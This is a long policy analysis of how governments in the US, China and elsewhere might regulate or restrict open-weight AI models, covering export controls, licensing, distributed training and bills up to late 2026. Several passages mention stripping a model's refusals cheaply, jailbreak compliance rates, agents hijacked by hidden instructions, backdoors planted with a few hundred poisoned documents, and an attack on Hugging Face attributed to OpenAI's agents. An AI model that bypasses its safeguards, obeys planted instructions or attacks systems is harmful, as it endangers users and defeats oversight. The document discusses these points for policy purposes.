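According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List in 2025, which would effectively have barred American companies from using their models without a license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. Such measures would stop most American businesses from using a Chinese model, but they wouldn't remove it from the internet.

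In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argued that Chinese models should face the same mandatory safety testing as any other model. If a foreign developer ignored the requirement, an American company that wanted to sell access to the model could submit it instead. Published models are easier to test than closed ones because the regulator can download them. The rule would address harms that come through commercial products, but it would do nothing about people who never use one.

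China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese release, and it took a step in that direction on October 16, 2026, when its commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of export restrictions. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reported that 23 of them concern AI. The draft's thresholds for large models include 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. If passing any one of these is enough, the draft would cover Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

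The ministry accepted comments until November 15, but exporters of anything on the draft list had to register with it from the start. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register if they sell a technology abroad, license it abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner, but that it is less clear what counts as exporting a model. A free public download under an open license arguably licenses the model abroad. If the ministry agrees, Moonshot would need permission to publish a model like K3.

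Such a rule could reduce the number of strong open-weight models more than any American measure, but safety may not be its main purpose. ChinaTalk describes the list as a way for China to use its dominance in certain technologies as leverage over other countries. A government with that aim might approve a dangerous release that served its interests.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control exports of model weights through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered "certain advanced closed-weight" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company would have needed a license to send such weights to many countries, for example to run the model in a foreign data center.

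BIS left published weights out of the rule. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, which makes sense because foreigners could already download something more powerful. Each time a more powerful open-weight model came out, the exemption would have covered more closed models.

The rule never took effect for weights. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS criticized the requirements as stifling to Americans in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) said they would have been the first U.S. export controls on model weights.

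BIS's order to Anthropic in June 2026 went further by treating letting a foreigner use a model as an export, even if the weights never left Anthropic's servers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to two provisions, a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on items that foreign military intelligence might use. It calls BIS's claim of authority over a model, and over access to one, novel. China's draft leaves access through an API uncontrolled. This makes more sense for a government that fears losing control of a technology, because a developer can cut off an API but can't take back weights.

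If BIS applied export controls to open weights, it would in effect ban their publication. People in any country can access a public download, and blocking foreign addresses would fail as soon as one American shared the files. An essay in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of every customer, which would destroy open access. The January 2025 rule exempted published weights, which avoided this problem but left the models that spread most easily uncontrolled.

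Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". That is right. Controls on chips and rented computing can delay the next model, and controls on a closed model can keep its weights private if its developer cooperates and nobody steals them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly favors controls on hardware, because weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges. Inspectors can trace a centrifuge because it is a large object, but a foreign programmer who has read how an encryption method works can recreate it.

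The comparison with encryption is a little too pessimistic. A few programmers could write a strong encryption program in the 1990s, but nobody can produce a frontier model's weights without the computing power to train it. Hardware controls therefore have more effect on AI than they could have had on encryption, until someone publishes the weights.

### Many small changes to a lawful model

Licensing is also hard to enforce when no single person builds the dangerous model. Suppose a company lawfully publishes a model trained just below the licensing threshold. One person fine-tunes it to write better code, a second trains it on reports of security flaws, a third removes its refusals, and a fourth connects it to hacking tools. The result might be dangerous enough to need a license, but it isn't obvious who should have applied.

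The law could hold people who modify a model responsible once their changes are large enough. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for the AI Act set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. Ten people could each add a tenth of the original computing, doubling the total, without any of them reaching the threshold. Computing is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since researchers removed Llama 2's refusals for about $200.

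A regulator could judge a model by what it can do and punish whoever published that version. But if four people modify a model in turn, the fourth may not know what the first three did, and most legal systems punish people more lightly for harm they could not foresee. Even supporters of open weights accept that the changes are hard to follow. Nvidia wrote in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

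Chains of modified models also cross borders. In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face started from Qwen. If someone in Canada improved Rio's model, a Canadian regulator would have authority over only that last step.

Seger and colleagues recommend that developers assess before release what others could turn a model into. This is the most practical answer, since it puts the duty on the one company that is easy to identify. But it also makes that company hold back a model because of what strangers might do with it, and the company can't foresee everything they might do.

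### Training spread over many sites

The chips in an ordinary training run sit close together because they must constantly exchange updates to the weights. One full exchange for a model with ten billion weights, at four bytes per weight, is 40 gigabytes, which takes more than five minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second line. A run may need tens of thousands of exchanges.

Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of its changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have used them to train models with up to ten billion parameters across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. If many small groups could pool their computers this way, no cloud provider would see a customer with 3,200 chips, and no single company would be the developer.

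Those runs were still small. Training ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 and less than a 1,600th of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold discussed in 2023. Larger models also have more data to exchange. A trillion weights at four bytes each would take nearly nine hours to send once over the same line, although compression can greatly reduce this.

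Distributed training was not yet a way around a license for frontier models in 2026, though it could help people train smaller models that need no license. A project that recruits many strangers over the internet is also hard to hide from a regulator. A few organizations that trust one another and each have a medium-sized data center pose a greater risk, because they could divide a large run among sites in several countries, each too small to require reporting.

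The technical answer would be chips that cannot be networked together in unapproved groups. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls such networking limits speculative and quotes an estimate that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. A government that wanted these limits in place by 2030 would have to start well before distributed training became a serious problem.

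### What a ban on open weights would involve

Proposals in 2026 to restrict Chinese models made enforcement a more urgent question. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could enforce it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on what the government bans.

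A ban on publication would be simple to enforce against American companies but would leave every foreign model online. A ban on hosting or selling a model would also affect foreign ones, but officials would have to keep a list of banned models and update it as modified versions appeared. Enforcing a ban on use would require inspecting private computers.

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises cases that a law would have to settle:

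- An American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers and sells nothing based on it. Only an informant or an inspection would reveal this.
- An American start-up improves a Chinese model. The law would have to define how much change makes it a new American one, and a generous definition would let companies keep the banned model under another name.
- Someone later hosts a modified version in Europe. American law could threaten the host if it did business in the United States, but European governments might object.

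The Atlantic Council compares the proposals to earlier campaigns against encryption and Bitcoin, neither of which ended in an outright ban, and recommends that governments regulate "conduct, not code". The comparison is fair as a warning about panic but weaker as a prediction, since a government that can't ban something completely may still restrict it.

Countries without large developers of their own would have little reason to enforce an American ban on open weights. American closed models are subject to sudden orders from Washington, so open weights are the main way for these countries to keep a model that no foreign government can shut off. Their hosting companies could also serve the customers that American hosts lost.

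### What partial enforcement achieves

Enforcement of this kind would never be complete, but it can still reduce harm, depending on whom it stops. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 people would use the unlicensed model and 1,000 of them mean to cause harm. A ban on commercial hosts and popular download sites might stop 90% of the honest users and 30% of those who mean harm. Total use would then fall by about 89%, but misuse would fall by only 30%.

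On those figures, the ban would mainly burden people who obey the law. But the 30% is a guess, and it would be higher for casual misusers than for criminal gangs or intelligence services. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that restrictions on Chinese models would not necessarily constrain adversaries, and Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) makes the same point about sophisticated attackers.

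The burden on honest users would be considerable. The Atlantic Council reports that in July 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published a letter against cutting off American access to foreign open models. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The signatories had an obvious interest in keeping that access, but the figure suggests that a ban would affect many ordinary businesses.

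For the most dangerous abilities, the more promising result is a delay that defenders could use to prepare. But controls on chips and first releases create that delay only if they cover nearly all developers close to the frontier, because a single release of the weights ends it for everyone.

Enforcement can also push users to places where nobody can monitor them, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns. A commercial host can keep logs, close accounts and answer a court's questions. If a government forbids commercial hosts to offer a model, the customers who most want it will rent their own chips or use a foreign host. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends relying more on the companies that provide access to models, because they are often in the best position to act. A government that can't remove a model from the internet may therefore do better to license the companies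 that host it, on condition that they watch for abuse, and to reserve outright bans for models so dangerous that even a small drop in the number of users would justify one.

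## US policy on open weights since 2023

No published federal rule has required an American developer to get permission before releasing a model's weights. Since 2023 the government has mostly collected information and let developers decide whether to release. Officials adopted this approach in 2024 because they thought the evidence for restrictions was too weak, and kept it in 2025 because they wanted American open models to succeed. The approach came under pressure in 2026, when the best open-weight models were Chinese.

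### The executive order and its inquiry

Section 4.2 of President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They had to say how they protected the training run, who held the weights and how the holders guarded them, and what red-team tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this an unprecedented use of the Act to regulate the commercial AI market.

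A company that had reported could still publish its weights. The threshold was also higher than the computation used to train the open models of the time. Meta trained the largest of them, Llama 3.1 405B, on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took roughly 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

The order's definition of a dangerous model was closer to GovAI's view than the order's threshold was. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", so a developer could not avoid it by training a model to refuse harmful requests.

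Section 4.6 gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with widely available weights, and on what the government should do about them. Commerce gave the work to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and the internet and is not a security agency. This choice probably suited the groups that wrote to Commerce with Mozilla in March 2024, because they had asked that national security agencies not develop the policy alone.

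In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, Withers (2024) thought growing costs and secrecy might increase the lag between the best closed models and comparable open ones. That was a reasonable guess when GPT-4 was a year old and no open model had matched it. Two years later, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at four months.

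### The NTIA report

NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on July 30, 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. NTIA considered restricting the release of weights and promoting it, but chose a middle option of monitoring the risks and building the capacity to respond. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

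As Kapoor and colleagues had urged, NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models by comparing them with closed models and older technology. It also considered benefits, such as letting people use a model without sending their data to anyone.

The report described monitoring in three steps:

1. Collect evidence, by supporting research and outside audits and by tracking indicators for each kind of risk.
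2. Evaluate the evidence against thresholds, decided beforehand, that would signal a need to reconsider the policy.
3. Act if a threshold is passed, which could mean restricting access to some models.

The second step was the most useful part of the plan because, without thresholds, officials can keep interpreting "insufficient evidence" however they want. The government does not appear to have published any thresholds.

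The policy also put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions, whereas GovAI's researchers had treated uncertainty as a reason for caution about release. The best argument for waiting is that dangerous abilities have so far tended to appear first in closed models, so a government that tests those models gets a warning before an open-weight model catches up. That argument depends on the length of the lag, because more than a year, as with GPT-4, leaves time to write a rule, but four months hardly does.

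President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting requirement and a rule Commerce had proposed the previous September to make the reports quarterly. The NTIA report was only advice, so there was nothing to repeal. BIS, another part of Commerce, had already adopted its reasoning. When BIS exempted published weights from its short-lived export rule that January, it explained that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", a passage quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Like the NTIA report, this wording left open the possibility of later restrictions.

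### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, went further than anything the federal government considered. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

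Early drafts of the bill defined a shutdown so broadly that critics read it as requiring developers to switch off every copy of a model, which no developer of open weights could do. Wiener amended the bill, and the final version covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

That change removed the impossible requirement, but the developer still had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives", which included copies modified by other people, did not cause critical harm. It also had to describe in its safety plan how its tests accounted for such modifications. Responsibility moved to the person making the changes only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Someone who removed a model's refusals for $200 would therefore not have become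 its developer, and the original company would have had to plan for that change.

This is close to a legal version of what Seger and colleagues had recommended in 2023. Meta and other opponents argued that companies would stop publishing weights rather than be held responsible for how others used them. They were probably right about models with dangerous abilities, but discouraging the release of those models was more or less the bill's purpose. For other models, the duty was less strict than it sounded, because it required "reasonable care" rather than a guarantee against harm. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which is effectively a marginal-risk test.

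Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection resembled the criticism that compute thresholds miss the models that matter. Neither objection concerned open weights, so the veto did not settle whether a developer should be responsible for modified copies of its model.

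Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report when they deploy one and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it does not ban risky releases.

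SB 53 counts publishing weights as deployment, because its definition covers making a model available for others to modify or copy. Its security requirement applies only to unreleased weights, as the White House commitments of 2023 did. A company may therefore publish any model it likes, provided it describes the risks. Like SB 1047, the law misses most of the models that people worried about in 2026. Kimi K3, for example, used about a sixth of the computing that would bring it under SB 53, according to the rough estimate given earlier.

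### From tolerating open models to promoting them

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan moved from NTIA's second option toward its third. The administration let developers choose between open and closed release but told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, partly by helping researchers and start-ups get computing power. In *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, Rogin and Frankel quote the plan's reason, which is that open models could become global standards and therefore "have geostrategic value". OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks after the plan came out.

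The plan still called for monitoring, asking CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, and the Manhattan Institute summarizes the results. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common methods of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked by hidden instructions as agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

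The Manhattan Institute suggests that this weakness may be a deliberate choice by China, but lower spending on safety training would explain it just as well. The comparison also provides little evidence about proliferation, since anyone who holds an American model's weights can remove its refusals too. The hijacking result matters more to businesses that want to build on an open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights don't inherently mean weak protection against hijacking.

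### The July letter

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Rogin and Frankel report that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best closed American model. Four days later, news broke that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, replied that more scrutiny could lead to regulatory capture, with safety rules entrenching the largest companies.

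The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2 and wrote that Microsoft had organized the letter. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, though both sell mostly closed models.

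OpenAI thus warned about open weights and signed a letter in their favor within the same week. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the signatories asked for little. They wanted more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions", but did not say when restrictions would stop being premature. As Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out, the letter never mentions China, although the reported ban plainly prompted it.

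The signatories conceded more than Mozilla's signatories had in 2023. They called the risks of open weights "real and distinct" and accepted that a developer loses control of weights on release. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models concentrates the risk of failure.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, chief executive Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, much as Anderljung and colleagues had in 2023.

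Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. This danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear was misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thought open weights potentially carried a higher risk here, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But a ban on use by American businesses would not help, because the people he worried about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

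He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Start-ups and academics with weaker models would be exempt. He acknowledged that the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree, and he thought it might agree on biological weapons out of self-interest.

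Amodei's main objection to the letter was that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponize a virus with easily obtained materials, while defense takes years, as even the American crash program for Covid vaccines showed. Shevlane and Dafoe had made the same distinction in 2020, and it is still the best reply to the claim that openness is safer in general. Amodei wanted tests to decide such questions, though a test of the model can only measure the attacker's side.

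He was vaguer about what happens when a model fails. The developer of a closed model could add better filters, but an open model would have to be withheld, at least for a while. A rule requiring that would be approval regulation, in Carpenter and Ezell's term. A developer who publishes weights would also have to test the worst version others could make, so the requirement would cost it more than it would cost Anthropic. This gives some support to Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, though the exemption for weaker models partly answers it.

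### Bills in Congress

By the autumn Congress had several bills that touched the question. None would ban open weights.

| Bill | What it would do | Consequence for open weights | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) | Commerce would promote American open models and publish assessments of models from adversary countries | Support for American models, public warnings about others | Passed a House subcommittee on September 1 |
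| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers would publish risk plans, report incidents and accept independent review | Duties depend on what a system can do | Introduced July 23; a sponsor outlined changes on November 19 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems | Very little | Introduced July 23, in committee |

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is the only one of these bills written for open models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) dates its introduction to August 27, so it cleared the subcommittee within a week. Its sponsor is Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. A release from his office, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), lists what the Commerce Department would have to assess in foreign models: data security,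 supply chains, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The bill repeats NTIA's monitoring approach but applies it only to foreign adversaries.

The release defines a qualifying open model as one that Americans develop and make available, and excludes models from adversary countries. It is unclear how this applies to the common case of an American model built on a Chinese one. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are of this kind, and Commerce would have to decide whether to support such models or warn about them.

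Representative Ted Lieu's Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to apply a shutdown rule to open weights. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Few developers earn that much from a model they give away, so the bill would mostly reach closed models, which their developers can already switch off.

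The FRONTIER Act bears on SB 53 because, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in areas such as risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter. The November outline from Lori Trahan, one of the Act's two sponsors, would instead preempt only the weaker state laws, but Broadband Breakfast wrote that no bill text had followed.

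Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, and it isn't clear what they will do about open weights. Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House committee on China, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States had to lead on open source and could not rely on Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models.

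### Proposals from outside government

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute proposed giving the big laboratories an exemption from antitrust law if they promised to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The laboratories want the exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation.

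The new idea is a schedule for releasing weights. American releases have been one-off decisions, so developers who built on Llama could not count on later models being open, as they found when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. But if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, an American laboratory that waits six months to publish will usually release something weaker than what people can already download, while one that waits two months will give away a model it is still trying to sell. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the range between too weak and too dangerous may be narrow.

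In the September article that opposed a ban, Hedlin proposed that the government instead promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety. He also suggested that closed laboratories could sell open developers the right to train on their models' answers. He argued that if the United States proposed safety rules for open weights without having frontier open models of its own, China would see the rules as an attempt to cripple its industry.

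That plan lets the government influence safety without a licensing law, because it can refuse to fund a dangerous model. It has no effect on developers who don't want the money. The safety standard would also have to be strict, since taxpayers would be funding a release that nobody could reverse.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the greater danger at present is that the government will restrict open models and harm innovation and liberty. It accepted that there may be valid questions about using Chinese models in some infrastructure. Its article doesn't discuss the main reason people treat open weights differently, which is that they cannot be recalled. It also wrongly blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* called policies that hold back American open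 weights the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI.

CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (July 2026) cited a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. It warned that without good tests, an open model could meet a poorly drawn standard for release and then spread everywhere. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) described a system in which Chinese companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China.

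China's draft export rules came out in October, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treated them as a possible turn away from the country's long-standing support for openness. If China does restrict open releases, much of the American case against restrictions will need rethinking. Hedlin, for example, assumes that Chinese models will keep spreading whatever Washington does. A review in Beijing would be closer to the pre-release check that GovAI's researchers wanted than anything in American law, though they would be unlikely to want the Chinese government to conduct it.

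### Which arguments of 2023 survived

Several arguments from the 2023 dispute recurred almost word for word. Howard, Ng and Mozilla had warned that safety rules would entrench the largest companies, and Sacks now makes the same argument. The signatories of the July letter repeated the claim that outside scrutiny makes models safer, with the same comparison to open-source software. On the other side, Amodei repeated the point that released weights cannot be recalled, which the letter's signatories also accepted by 2026.

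The main companies now rarely mention licensing in their public statements. In 2023 Altman suggested licenses to the Senate. In 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests, and in early December even Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a select committee that open and closed AI alike should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. The remaining dispute is over whether evaluation is compulsory and whether anyone can act on a bad result. Structured access, which Seger and colleagues had offered as a substitute for openness, also came up much less, perhaps because customers had seen from the June order against Anthropic how suddenly access can end.

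In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to keep China from getting advanced American models, but by 2026 officials were discussing how to block Americans' access to Chinese models.

The national arguments are mostly new. Supporters of openness now talk about leadership, low prices and control over one's own systems, while Mozilla's signatories talked about research and accountability. Abroad, control also means independence from Washington. After the June order, Japan's Sakana advertised a model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls, according to an essay in Lawfare. Opponents of Chinese models worry that hidden backdoors, censorship or insecure code could harm the people who use them. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which as few as 250 planted documents put a backdoor in a language model, though it says there is no public evidence that China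 has done this. These are reasons to be careful about whose model a power company installs, but they have little to do with the 2023 worry about what a criminal could do with the weights at home. A ban written to address one of these problems would do little about the other.

The federal government still monitors open weights without restricting them, but the reasons for this policy have changed. In 2024, NTIA said there was too little evidence to justify restrictions, so better evidence could have changed its position. In 2026, the usual reason is that American restrictions would leave China to dominate open-weight models. Test results showing that open weights are dangerous would not rebut this argument, because the Chinese models would still be online.
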